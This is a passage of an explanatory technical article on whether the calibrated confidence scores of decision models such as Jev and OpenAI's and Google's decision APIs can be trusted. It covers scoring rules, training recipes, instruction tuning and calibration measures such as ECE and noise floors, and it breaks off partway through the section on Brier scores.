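# How far to trust the confidence scores of decision models in unfamiliar and underrepresented cases

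## Decision models and what a calibrated score promises

A decision model is a machine-learning model that reads some material and a question with a fixed list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It doesn't write text. Software uses the probabilities to sort a message, pick the next step in a program or hand a case to a person. TypeSafe AI, an AI lab, released the first of the current products, Jev, in September 2026, and OpenAI and Google followed within two months. Programs act on most of the answers without anyone reading them first, so they depend on answers given a probability of 0.93 being correct about 93% of the time.

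*Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) introduces decision models with the example of a support ticket. A customer complains of being charged twice for a subscription and wants the money back today. The support system has to decide which team should get the ticket, how urgent it is, and whether the customer is asking for a refund. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a decision model returns probabilities of 0.93 for the billing team, 0.05 for technical support and 0.02 for sales. For urgency it returns 0.68 for high, 0.27 for normal and 0.05 for low, and it gives a probability of 0.98 that the customer wants a refund. The model's confidence in each answer is the probability it gives its top option, here 0.93, 0.68 and 0.98. The company's programmers have set a threshold of 0.90, so the program acts on any answer with at least that confidence and leaves the rest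 to a person. It sends the ticket to the billing queue and opens a refund form, but whoever picks up the ticket has to judge the urgency.

The ticket, or whatever else the model judges, is called the state, and the answers the caller allows are called the options. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its interface lists three question types, and OpenAI's *Decisions* guide covers the same three. In the note *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026), a developer who wrote plugins for both services, calls the two interfaces very similar.

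| Question type | TypeSafe's name | OpenAI's name | Asked of the ticket | What Jev returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | noul | predicate | Does the customer want a refund? | One number from 0 to 1 |
| Choice | choice | choice | Which team should handle this? | The chosen option, a probability for each option, a confidence value |
| Rating | score | score | How urgent is this? | A score, a probability for each level, a confidence value |

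TypeSafe reports the confidence value in a separate field from the probabilities. Programmers should check how the vendor calculates this value before treating it as the probability of the top option.

Jev evaluates each question separately against the same state, so its answers about one ticket can conflict. For example, it can give a high probability to a refund request and also to the sales team. TypeSafe AI recommends asking questions that a highly knowledgeable person could settle in a few seconds, and advises developers to break up larger ones. To rate a startup pitch, for instance, they should ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combine the scores in their own code. This makes each answer easier to get right, but the program also relies more on the scores. For example, a program might act only when three answers all point the same way.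 If each has a 0.95 chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95³, or about 0.86.

### How this differs from a classifier or a chat model

Models that return a probability for each label, such as conventional spam filters, are decades old. But a conventional classifier learns one task from labelled examples of that task, and Ling, Xue and Ye (2026) point out in *Jev in the Wild* that changing its list of labels often requires new data and retraining. A decision model takes the question and the options in ordinary words with each call, so a company that opens a fourth support team can add it to the list of options without retraining the model.

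Because of that convenience, a developer may be the first person to ask a decision model a particular question, with particular options, about a particular kind of material. In that case, no one has checked the scores for that combination. The people who train a spam filter, by contrast, can set aside some of the mail they collected to check its probabilities.

A chat model can answer the same questions, but according to *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), the developer has to phrase the decision as a prompt, parse the answer out of the generated text and pay for each generated token, and usually gets no reliable probability. The developer can ask the model how sure it is, but a reply of "90%" is also generated text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the launch post by TypeSafe's founder, calls such estimates overconfident and inconsistent.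 Almeida was selling the alternative, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), an independent handbook for engineers, agrees, calling them "notoriously poorly calibrated".

Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true in the narrow sense that a model confined to three team names cannot output a fourth, and its output always fits the format the program requires. It can still choose the wrong team, and only the probability can reveal that mistake, since a wrong answer fits the format too.

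### Calibration

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains calibration with a system that screens retina images for disease. If the system is well calibrated, half of the images it gives a 50% chance of disease should show disease, as should 80% of those it gives an 80% chance. A doctor can then treat a patient with a 30% chance of disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, whereas a yes/no classifier would label both healthy.

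Applied to the top option of a decision model, the condition is

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every value of p.

When a model is calibrated, a share p of all the answers it gives with confidence p is right. For a yes/no question, a returned score of 0.10 means a confidence of 0.90 in "no".

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. If a ticket scored 0.93 for billing, finding out which team it belongs to can't show that the score was wrong. Checking the score takes a few hundred such tickets, with the right team known for each. According to ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, someone who knows the loss an error causes can use a calibrated model to estimate the average loss over many cases, but good calibration does not by itself make the model useful for deciding any one of them.

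A perfectly calibrated model can still be worthless. Suppose one ticket in ten asks for a refund, and a model returns 0.10 for every ticket without reading it. Exactly a tenth of the tickets with that score are refund requests, so the model is perfectly calibrated. It is also 90% accurate, since "no" is right nine times in ten. But it gives a customer who was charged twice the same score as someone asking about opening hours. To be useful, a model must also give high scores to right answers and low scores to wrong ones.

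A model can be accurate without being well calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. A model that is right 95% of the time and always returns 0.99 is accurate but badly calibrated, because one in twenty of its answers is wrong while its scores imply one in a hundred. A model that is right 70% of the time and always returns 0.70 is well calibrated, even though it makes six times as many mistakes.

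### What a program does with the number

Google PAIR, a research group that publishes illustrated explanations of machine learning, notes that most applications discard the exact score. A rain classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each day, and the software uses a threshold to turn that number into "rain" or "no rain". For that use, it hardly matters whether 0.8 means an 80% chance of rain, as long as rainy days score higher than dry ones.

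Automation with a threshold requires more, because the company wants to know in advance how many errors it will let through. Suppose the program handles 1,000 tickets with a threshold of 0.90, accepting 600 answers and sending the other 400 tickets to people. The accepted share, 60%, is the coverage. If the model is calibrated and the average confidence of the 600 answers is 0.96, about 24 of them will be wrong, and the company can calculate this without checking any tickets. But if only 88% of the 600 are right, there are 72 errors, three times the expected number, even though the scores are the same.

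A model is overconfident if its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, as in the second case, and underconfident if the reverse is true. Underconfidence does less damage, since it leads people to review tickets that the software could have handled. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of the mismatch, groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

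### The products and what their makers claim for them

Almeida's post is dated 14 September 2026, and early access began the next day, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an early audit of the evidence on such models. Almeida, who had worked at OpenAI on the methods behind ChatGPT, described a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which is meant to reward probabilities that match outcomes. TypeSafe calls the result a System One model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. The company charges 4.2 cents per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read) and nothing for output, and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds.

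Open models followed within weeks. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), an October study of legal citations, mentions Laya, a 421-million-parameter model whose weights anyone can download, and a community index of more than 170 decision models. In November, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) cited two public leaderboards with 205 and 228 entries, and tested a model from Microsoft among others. Hobbyists can run the smaller models at home. In *One day, one feature*, k33g (2026) used a three-billion-parameter model from Liquid AI to pick spells for a Dungeons & Dragons wizard.

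OpenAI released its Decisions API, a paid service built on its model GPT-6 Luna, in beta on 6 October and generally on 22 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). It accepts text and images, and up to 400 questions per request. Google entered the market on 11 November with the Gemini Decisions API, according to Deutscher's trade press article *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API* (2026).

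OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) leads with speed and cost, and says the service is up to ten times as fast as the same model in its ordinary interface. Google's *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) promises "fast, calibrated multimodal decisions". TypeSafe makes the broadest claim, with Almeida stating that all of Jev's answers come with calibrated probabilities. Almeida's post defines "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property than the one defined above. A model that is right 60% of the time at confidence 0.80 and 75% of the time at 0.95 fits this definition but is overconfident at both levels.

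TypeSafe has published little that would let an outsider check the stronger reading. According to *Typed Decision Models*, the company gives no results on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev with the average answer of two leading models. Agreement with those models is some evidence of quality, but they can be wrong together, and the comparison cannot show how often an answer at 0.90 is true. Rafe and Das (2026), who used Jev to code police reports of road crashes, note in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* that TypeSafe's documentation describes the probabilities as "optimized against outcomes" without giving their precision or bounds. Their own measurements show that the numbers come in steps of 0.01, so a confidence of 1.00 is presumably a rounded figure rather than a statement of certainty. The same caution applies to the 0.0 that Willison got from OpenAI's service when asking whether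 a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals.

Early independent results are mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* summarizes the research to that point: decision models do best when the evidence they are given settles the answer, they often overstate the probability of their top option, and their calibration changes with the wording of the question. The last finding makes it hard to generalize about calibration, since each developer writes their own questions.

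### Who uses them, and for which cases

Ling and colleagues found 2,170 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used Jev as of 22 September, one week after its release. Developers had created 1,865 of them that week and added Jev to 305 existing projects. The model judged whether an input had a given attribute in 77% of the projects, scored or ranked things in 52%, and chose an action in 31%. More than a third used all three question types. The largest of eight application categories, content and expert tasks, held only 17.8% of the projects. Another 175 projects (about 8%) dealt with review and approval or with security and compliance, where a confident mistake can have serious consequences.

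These counts describe what developers tried in an enthusiastic first week. An AI agent inspected and labelled the repositories, and a second agent checked the key labels. The search did not cover private and commercial systems, and the evidence on commercial use comes mainly from vendors' own examples. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a press version of the company's announcement, a manager at the document-storage firm Box describes sorting business documents and sending the lower-confidence cases to reviewers, the same approach as the ticket rule. On 30 insurance certificates, Box reports the same accuracy as with OpenAI's ordinary interface, at about five times the speed. Thirty documents are too few to tell whether the confidence scores identify the right cases for review.

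Because these uses are so varied, a claim that a model gives "calibrated probabilities" is incomplete unless it specifies the population of cases. The P in the definition is a share of some population, and the same model can satisfy the condition on one population and fail it on another. Confidence scores deserve particular suspicion in unfamiliar and underrepresented cases.

Suppose the support company has checked the model's scores against 20,000 old tickets, each marked with the right team. Sixty of them are in Welsh. Welsh-speaking customers are an underrepresented group because the data contain only a small number of their tickets. The company later starts selling home batteries, and someone writes in about a smell of burning. That ticket is an unfamiliar case because the data contain no tickets of that kind.

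Confidence scores can be accurate on average but too high for an underrepresented group. Suppose a model answered 1,000 tickets with confidence 0.90 and got 900 right, as it should. It got 865 of the 950 English tickets right (91%), but only 35 of the 50 Welsh ones (70%), so Welsh tickets went wrong three times as often as the score implied. The company can discover this by splitting its records by language, though with only 50 answers the true Welsh figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 57% to 83%. Technical support may well be the right team for the burning battery, and 0.93 may be a fair probability for it, but the company has no records to check this against.

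"The data" can also mean either the vendor's training data or the customer's own checked examples. A general model may well have been trained on a lot of text about battery fires, and could then handle the ticket well even though the company has never seen one like it. But its training data may also contain little about them. *Typed Decision Models* lists Jev's architecture, training data and reward among the things TypeSafe keeps private, so a customer can tell which cases are new to the company but can't look up which are new to the model.

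## How a model turns a question into probabilities

TypeSafe keeps Jev's inner workings private, but the builders of open decision models have published how theirs work, and the main steps are much the same in all of those models. The model takes in the state, the question and the options together and produces a raw score for each option in a single run. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

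### One pass, one score per option

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of the model's security, gives an example in which a customer writes that an app crashes on startup and that they need help today. Jev is asked whether the billing, technical or delivery team should handle the ticket, and it returns probabilities of 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02, respectively.

A developer can get numbers like these from an ordinary language model, which computes a raw score (a logit) for every token that could come next in a text. A chat program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next. In an example from Tahir's *Build your own decision model* (2026), a short structured reply takes eleven runs. To get a decision instead, Tahir labelled the options A to E, ended the prompt with "Answer:", ran the model once and kept only the scores of the five letters.

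Softmax then does the conversion. If option k has raw score z_k, its probability is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose the scores for the crash report were 1.4 for billing, 4.9 for technical and 1.0 for delivery (these are invented, since Jev's are private). The exponentials are about 4.1, 134.3 and 2.7. They add up to 141.1, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02.

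The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores, so adding ten to all three changes nothing. Wider gaps give the top answer a higher probability. Doubling all three scores would raise technical's probability to 0.999, and halving them would lower it to 0.76. Technical wins every time, so the accuracy stays the same. The probabilities also sum to one even if none of the teams is right. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (Rahimi, Alemohammad and colleagues, 2026) points out that softmax guarantees a valid probability distribution, but not that the probabilities match how often the answers are right.

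In Tahir's test of a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, the model's confidence didn't match its accuracy. Asked where one would most likely find a bat, with options including a cave, an attic and a baseball game, the model gave the cave a probability of 0.998. It answered 59% of 1,221 common-sense questions correctly. On 809 of them its confidence was above 0.90, averaging 0.99, but only 70% of those answers were right. Tahir's explanation is that the letter scores are predictions of the next token, and nothing has yet tied them to the chance of a correct answer.

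Larger models choose better answers this way, even without extra training. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) read the option letters of Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, which averaged 88.4% accuracy on seven public sets of decisions, compared with 88.0% for Jev.

Answering in a single pass lowers accuracy when a question needs several steps. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained 27-billion-parameter model with and without written reasoning before its answer. Reasoning raised accuracy from 89.1% to 96.9% on one set of new decision tasks and from 87.5% to 96.8% on another. Across three models, the difference was largest for exact calculations such as comparing dates, where accuracy was 56–66% in one pass and 98–100% with reasoning. The raw scores can help identify these errors. When Chen and colleagues used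 reasoning only for cases where the top two options had close scores, they recovered a median of 92% of the lost accuracy on their development sets.

### Option letters or a trained head

Reading letters is simple, but a letter's score also reflects things unrelated to the case, such as the order of the options. Even after training, the four-billion-parameter model of Geuter and colleagues changed its answer on about 6% of choice and yes/no questions when they reversed the order. Sorting the options alphabetically before building the prompt removes the problem with no measurable drawback.

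The letters may also receive only part of the model's next-token probability. With the usual chat prompt, Gemma 4 31B puts 99.99% of that probability on them. With a plain prompt, its share falls to 70%, and Qwen3.5-4B's falls to 30%. Softmax over the letters discards the rest, so a reported 0.90 may be 90% of a fairly small share of the total probability.

The alternative is a decision head, a small set of extra weights that computes one score per option directly from the model's internal state. Ding, Jin and Ji (2026), in *Bongard*, describe an open model of 7.5 billion parameters, of which the head takes up 1.3 million. One half of the model reads the state. The other half reads the question with every option written out in full, and there is a marker after each option and another at the end of the question. At each marker the model has computed a list of 2,560 numbers. Call the list at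 option i's marker h_i and the list at the end marker g. The score of option i is

z_i = w·h_i + (W_c h_i)·(W_g g) / √256,

where w, W_c and W_g are learned weights. The first term rates the option from its own marker. The second rates it in the light of the whole question, including options further down the list. The head has to multiply h_i and g together, because a separate term for g would add the same amount to every option and cancel out in the softmax. For a yes/no question the options are true and false, and for a rating they are the levels.

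So far the trained head has not made models more accurate. In an experiment reviewed in *Typed Decision Models*, Yu and Yao gave both designs the same underlying model, data and training budget, and found that the head did not improve average accuracy. Geuter and colleagues scored systems out of 100 on a mix of accuracy and calibration. Training only a head on top of Gemma 4 31B gave 78.9, no better than the untrained model's 79.6. Keeping the letter readout unchanged and training LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added throughout the network, gave 84.9. Chen and colleagues likewise found that training only the letter readout recovers almost none of the benefit of full training. The information a model has computed by the end of the pass seems to matter more than how the scores are read from it.

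The design may matter more for consistency. *Typed Decision Models* also reports Sun and colleagues' test of yes/no option names. An open model that averages over the full text of each option flipped its answer in 19.5% of cases, compared with 76.9% for one that scores a single marker per option. The two models differ in other ways too, so the readout may not fully explain the gap.

Nobody outside TypeSafe knows which design Jev uses, but the order of the options affects its output too. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked Jev a two-option probability question 500 times. It always chose correctly, but the right answer got an average probability of 0.94 when it came first and 0.87 when it came second. Splitting up the question can also matter. *Typed Decision Models* reports that the probabilities in one simulation of survey populations were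 much better calibrated when researchers asked a separate yes/no question about each option and rescaled the results to sum to one than when they asked a single choice question.

### The penalty that training minimises

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a penalty, which is calculated from the model's probabilities and the right answer to each training example. If the penalty is a proper scoring rule, its average is lowest when the model reports the true probability. Developers mostly use one of two such rules, the Brier penalty or the log penalty, also called cross-entropy. For a yes/no question where the model gives "yes" a probability of q, the Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is yes and q² if it is no. The log penalty is −ln(q) for a yes and −ln(1 − q) for a no.

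Suppose a model can't tell 100 refund-related tickets apart, and 70 of them are refund requests. If it reports 0.70 for each, the Brier penalty is 0.09 on each of the 70 and 0.49 on each of the other 30, which averages 0.21. If it reports 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.0025 on each of the 70 but rises to 0.9025 on each of the other 30, and the average rises to 0.2725. The last column of the table shows a penalty that is not a proper scoring rule. The training program draws an answer at random according to the model's probabilities and applies a penalty of 1 if the answer is wrong.

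| Reported probability (true share 0.70) | Average Brier penalty | Average log penalty | Average penalty for a wrong drawn answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.2100 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.95 | 0.2725 | 0.935 | 0.320 |
| 0.99 | 0.2941 | 1.389 | 0.304 |

The average Brier and log penalties are both lowest at 0.70. For a true share t and a stated probability q, the average Brier penalty is t(1 − t) + (q − t)². The model can reduce the first term only by learning to tell the tickets apart, and the second is zero only when q equals t. The log penalty is harsher on confident mistakes. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence receives a log penalty of 4.6, and this penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 1, whereas the Brier penalty for a yes/no question never exceeds 1.

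The penalty for wrong answers alone keeps falling as the reported probability rises, so a model trained on it learns to report certainty. This is a hazard in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and gets a reward for each. Ding and colleagues correct it by subtracting the model's own probability for the drawn answer from the reward. For the model that reports 0.95, the average reward when the program draws "yes" is 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25, which lowers the probability of "yes". When the program draws "no", the average is 0.30 − 0.05 = +0.25, which raises the probability of "no" and so also lowers that of "yes". The probability of "yes" settles only at 0.70, where both averages are zero. Ding and colleagues prove that on average this corrected reward changes the weights as the Brier penalty would, up to a constant factor.

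A proper scoring rule therefore rewards a model for being right on average over its training data. Rahimi and colleagues write the objective as an average over a distribution of states, questions, option lists and answers, so a case that is rare in this distribution has little effect on the result. Molas (2026) describes one consequence in *Jev can't be calibrated*. Jev gives two companies the same probability of spam for the same email and question, so it can't be calibrated for both if such emails are more often spam at one than at the other.

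This argument doesn't fully support the title of Molas's post, since a customer whose cases resemble the training data could well receive calibrated scores. But even for those cases the incentive is weaker than it looks, because a model sees a limited number of examples and can learn them too well. When Geuter and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B with the log penalty, its calibration score on separate test questions peaked at 94.2 after 1,500 steps and fell to 91.8 after 3,000, while its accuracy score kept rising until step 2,400. A likely reason is that once a model gets most of its training examples right, it can lower the penalty further just by making its scores more extreme. Bongard also became more overconfident midway through training. Its expected calibration error on outside data rose from 0.12 to 0.15 in a stage that taught it to recognise rephrased questions, even though proper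 scoring rules remained part of the objective.

### TypeSafe's method and the open recipes

Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD), the method used to train Jev, is meant to reward "epistemically honest probabilities". Almeida contrasts it with the two usual methods for the last stage of training a chat model, which reward replies that people prefer or answers that a program can verify. RLCD's name and stated aim suggest a reward like the corrected one above, but TypeSafe has not published the reward. Almeida says that Jev is neither small nor a language model. *Typed Decision Models* concludes that outsiders can't separate the effect of RLCD from the effects of Jev's size and data.

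Geuter and colleagues built what they consider their closest equivalent by giving a four-billion-parameter model the extra option to abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 3 and abstaining scored 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. This reward alone teaches a model only whether that chance is above or below 0.75, so they averaged it with the log penalty. The calibration error fell from 0.092 to 0.076. But the advantage disappeared (0.094 against 0.092) after the standard correction, which divides the raw scores by a fitted number called the temperature. None of the other penalties they tried, including Brier, improved on the log penalty by more than 0.01 after that correction.

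Their main recipe uses no reinforcement learning. They trained LoRA adapters and a head with the log penalty on 261,561 decisions, shuffling the order of the options during training. On six public datasets, the resulting model had an average calibration error of 0.062, against 0.066 for Jev, so ordinary training can produce scores about as well calibrated as TypeSafe's. No one can train the same model on the same data with and without RLCD, so this comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from RLCD.

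Other open recipes differ mainly in their data. Chen and colleagues added invented decision tasks with unfamiliar rules and labels, because training on familiar tasks had not reliably improved results on new ones. Ding and colleagues had Bongard judge possible moves in 29 simulated environments, including games and business simulations. They played out or calculated the consequences of each legal move and trained the model on the resulting probabilities.

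### Outcomes or the answers of larger models

Training with a proper scoring rule moves the model's probabilities towards the answers given as correct in the training data. In Bongard's simulations, those answers are what actually happened after a move. But outcomes and human labels are expensive to collect, so developers often use a larger or slower model as a teacher. For most of their public data, Geuter and colleagues trained on the average of the dataset's own label and a teacher's probabilities. For about 60,000 questions written by language models, they used the teacher's probabilities alone.

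In part of the training by Chen and colleagues, a teacher model reasons through each question four times, and the share of its votes for each answer becomes the smaller model's target. Three votes out of four for billing give a target of 0.75, which measures how consistently the teacher answers. Suppose the teacher chooses billing all four times for a certain kind of ticket, but billing is right for only 80% of such tickets. The smaller model then learns to report a probability near 1.00, which predicts the teacher's answer well but is much too high as an estimate of the chance that billing is right. Chen and colleagues discarded questions on which the teacher's reasoning disagreed with the answer it had intended when it wrote them, but they acknowledge that this tests consistency rather than correctness.

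TypeSafe says it optimises Jev's probabilities against outcomes, but it doesn't say which ones. Its published evaluation instead measures agreement with two larger models. Such agreement is useful to a company that wants to replace one of those models with something cheaper, but at least one model without decision training does about as well. On 348 example decisions that TypeSafe has made public, Jev chose the most likely reference answer 87.0% of the time, and Geuter and colleagues got 87.5% from Gemma 4 31B.

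Labels from a model can also be unstable. Chen and colleagues used a public test of 2,000 decisions on which other developers had reported results for Jev and the open model Laya. The labels came from a teacher model, and its makers found them only 73.5% repeatable.

### How instruction tuning changes confidence

Most open decision models start from a language model that has already gone through pretraining and instruction tuning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text under the log penalty, a proper scoring rule. In instruction tuning, it learns to follow requests and give answers that people want, an objective that need not reward honest probabilities.

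Geuter and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, using the same plain prompt and their own set of 2,352 decisions. The figures are average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.6 | +14.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +1.3 | +23.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +10.2 | +0.8 |

Instruction tuning made both Gemma models heavily overconfident, while the average confidence of their pretrained versions was within two points of their accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B showed the opposite pattern, so a developer has to check each model. Even when average confidence is close to accuracy, a model can be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others.

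Starting from the pretrained version would be a poor remedy for overconfidence, because it makes much worse decisions. Even after decision training, the pretrained Gemma 4 31B reached only 70.3 on the combined measure of accuracy and calibration, while the instruction-tuned version reached 79.6 without that training. Decision training also removes most of the instruction-tuned version's overconfidence. To make its confidence match its accuracy, its scores had to be divided by about 6 to 7 before the training, but by only 1.1 to 1.6 afterwards.

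### Jev's separate confidence field

The confidence field that Jev returns with choice and rating answers comes from a formula applied to the probabilities, so it contains no further evidence about whether the answer is right. Imperatrice and colleagues set out the two versions. For a choice between n options with top probability p, the field is

(n·p − 1) / (n − 1).

The confidence score is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. In between, it is always lower than the top probability. For two options at 0.75 and 0.25, the score is 0.50, even if the model is perfectly calibrated, so that three quarters of the answers it gives a probability of 0.75 are right.

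The formula for a rating depends on how far the probability spreads along the scale. It multiplies each level's probability by that level's distance from the most likely level and adds the results to get a spread D. The field is 1 − D/D₀, or 0 if that is negative, where D₀ is the average distance of the levels from the middle of the scale. The urgency rating of the double-charged customer had probabilities of 0.05 on low, 0.27 on normal and 0.68 on high. D is therefore 0.27 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.37 and D₀ is 2/3, so the field is 0.445.

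| Question | Probabilities | Top probability | Confidence field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 2 options | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Choice, 3 options | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Rating, 3 levels | 0.05, 0.27, 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.445 |
| Rating, 3 levels | 0.27, 0.05, 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.115 |
| Rating, 10 levels | 0.50 on each of two neighbouring levels | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The two three-level ratings are equally likely to be right about "high", but their values in the field are very different. On the ten-level scale, the field is higher than the top probability, so a program that treated 0.80 as the chance of the exact level being right would greatly underestimate the number of errors. Applying one threshold to this field across several questions therefore sets a different standard for each question.

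Jev can also report high confidence in a wrong answer. Imperatrice and colleagues asked it whether it was more probable that a person had a certain occupation, or that the person had that occupation and also belonged to an activist group. The second can never be more probable than the first. Jev answered the well-known version of this puzzle correctly 500 times out of 500, but got an adapted version wrong all 500 times. For the wrong answers, the confidence field averaged 94% or 95%, depending on the order of the options. This is weak evidence about calibration because it comes from one question asked 500 times, but it shows that asking again wouldn't have exposed the error. In a follow-up with 30 such puzzles, Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses.

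Other products alter their probabilities differently. The software that Geuter and colleagues released with their models moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer, so when it returns 0.801, the model may have computed 0.55. JevBench, a public leaderboard for decision models, counts yes/no answers with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 as wrong.

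## Measuring whether the probabilities are right

A developer checks a model's calibration by running it on test cases with known answers, grouping its answers by confidence and counting the right ones in each group. Most published calibration figures for decision models start from counts like these. Several measures turn the counts into a single number, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

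### The reliability diagram and expected calibration error

Suppose a model sorts 100 test tickets and returns only two different confidence values.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A reliability diagram plots one point for each group, with confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here the first point lies below the diagonal, because the model is overconfident at 0.90, and the second lies slightly above it. With 48 right out of 60, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.88, and with 26 out of 40, from 0.50 to 0.78. Only the overconfidence is reasonably well established, because the first range excludes the model's confidence of 0.90, while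 the second includes its confidence of 0.60.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, n is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of right answers in the group and conf_b is its average confidence. For the 100 tickets, the ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The gap between the overall average confidence (0.78) and the overall accuracy (0.74) is only 0.04, because the underconfidence at 0.60 cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.90. ECE avoids this by dropping the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

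### How ECE can mislead

Real models return dozens of different confidence values, so the developer has to sort them into ranges, or bins, and the ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.81, of which 45 are right, and 50 at 0.89, of which 40 are right. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.8 and 0.9. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. With fifteen equal bins, the two values are separated and the ECE is 0.09. Using ten bins also hides the more serious problem that the more confident answers were right less often.

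Narrower bins don't always help. In the earlier example with the Welsh tickets, all 1,000 answers had a confidence of 0.90 and 900 were right, so the ECE is zero with any set of bins.

The usual ECE also checks only the top option's probability. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) gives this limitation as a reason for building a different test. Suppose one ticket gets probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 for the three teams, and another gets 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. ECE treats the two answers identically. But a company that copies a ticket to the second most likely team whenever that team's probability exceeds 0.25 relies on a probability that ECE doesn't check.

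Small samples push ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.90 confidence, the chance that exactly nine are right is about 39%. Any other result leaves a gap between confidence and accuracy. Because ECE ignores whether a gap is positive or negative, chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. More bins make this worse, since each holds fewer answers.

### The noise floor

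An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the noise floor, which is the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same number of cases. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) calculates this floor for each model and question in its benchmark. The benchmark consists of generated tickets, emails and other records, with labels that follow from a stated rule.

Sharma and colleagues keep the model's confidence values but replace each actual result with a random one, whose chance of being "right" equals the confidence. This simulates a perfectly calibrated model, so any ECE it produces is due to chance. They repeat this 200 times and average the ECE to get the floor. For the 100 tickets in the first table, the floor is about 0.043, so the measured ECE of 0.08 is 1.9 times the floor. They report that this ratio averages 1 for a calibrated model and can reach about 1.5 by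 chance, so the model in the example is probably miscalibrated.

On 500 test cases, Sharma and colleagues found that the floor ranged from 0.002, for questions with near-certain answers, to 0.049, for ratings with widely spread probabilities. An ECE of 0.04 would therefore be a serious failing on the first kind of question but no more than chance would produce on the second.

The ratio shows how strong the evidence of miscalibration is, not how large the miscalibration is. With 10,000 tickets in the same proportions as in the example, the floor would drop to about 0.004 and the ratio would rise to about 19, though the model would be no worse. The results for Jev on four TypedBench questions show why a developer needs both figures. The last column gives a version of the calibration error calculated without bins.

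| Question | Accuracy | ECE ÷ noise floor | Calibration error without bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| How urgent is the email? (rating) | 100% | 1.9 | 0.004 |
| Which type of attack is it? (choice) | 100% | 1.8 | 0.014 |
| What priority should the ticket have? (rating) | 87.4% | 2.2 | 0.081 |
| Is the email phishing? (yes/no) | 98.4% | 4.3 | 0.123 |

The first and third questions have similar ratios, but the error on the third is twenty times as large. Jev was nearly always right on the phishing question, and the error there is underconfidence. Its average confidence must have been around 0.86.

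The redrawing treats every case as independent, but the 500 tickets come from only 15 templates, and tickets from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Sharma and colleagues resampled whole templates for this reason when they estimated the cost of wrong priorities. The noise floor was calculated without this adjustment, so a ratio of 2.2 on the tickets is weaker evidence than it would be on 500 unrelated messages.

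### Brier score, log loss and slope

The model that gave every ticket a 0.10 chance of being a refund request would have an ECE of zero. The Brier and log penalties also measure how well a model tells cases apart, and developers use them for testing as well as training.

Applied to whether the top option is right, the Brier penalty averages 0.194 over the 100 tickets in the first table. Allan Murphy showed in 1973, in a meteorology journal, how to split such a score into three parts:

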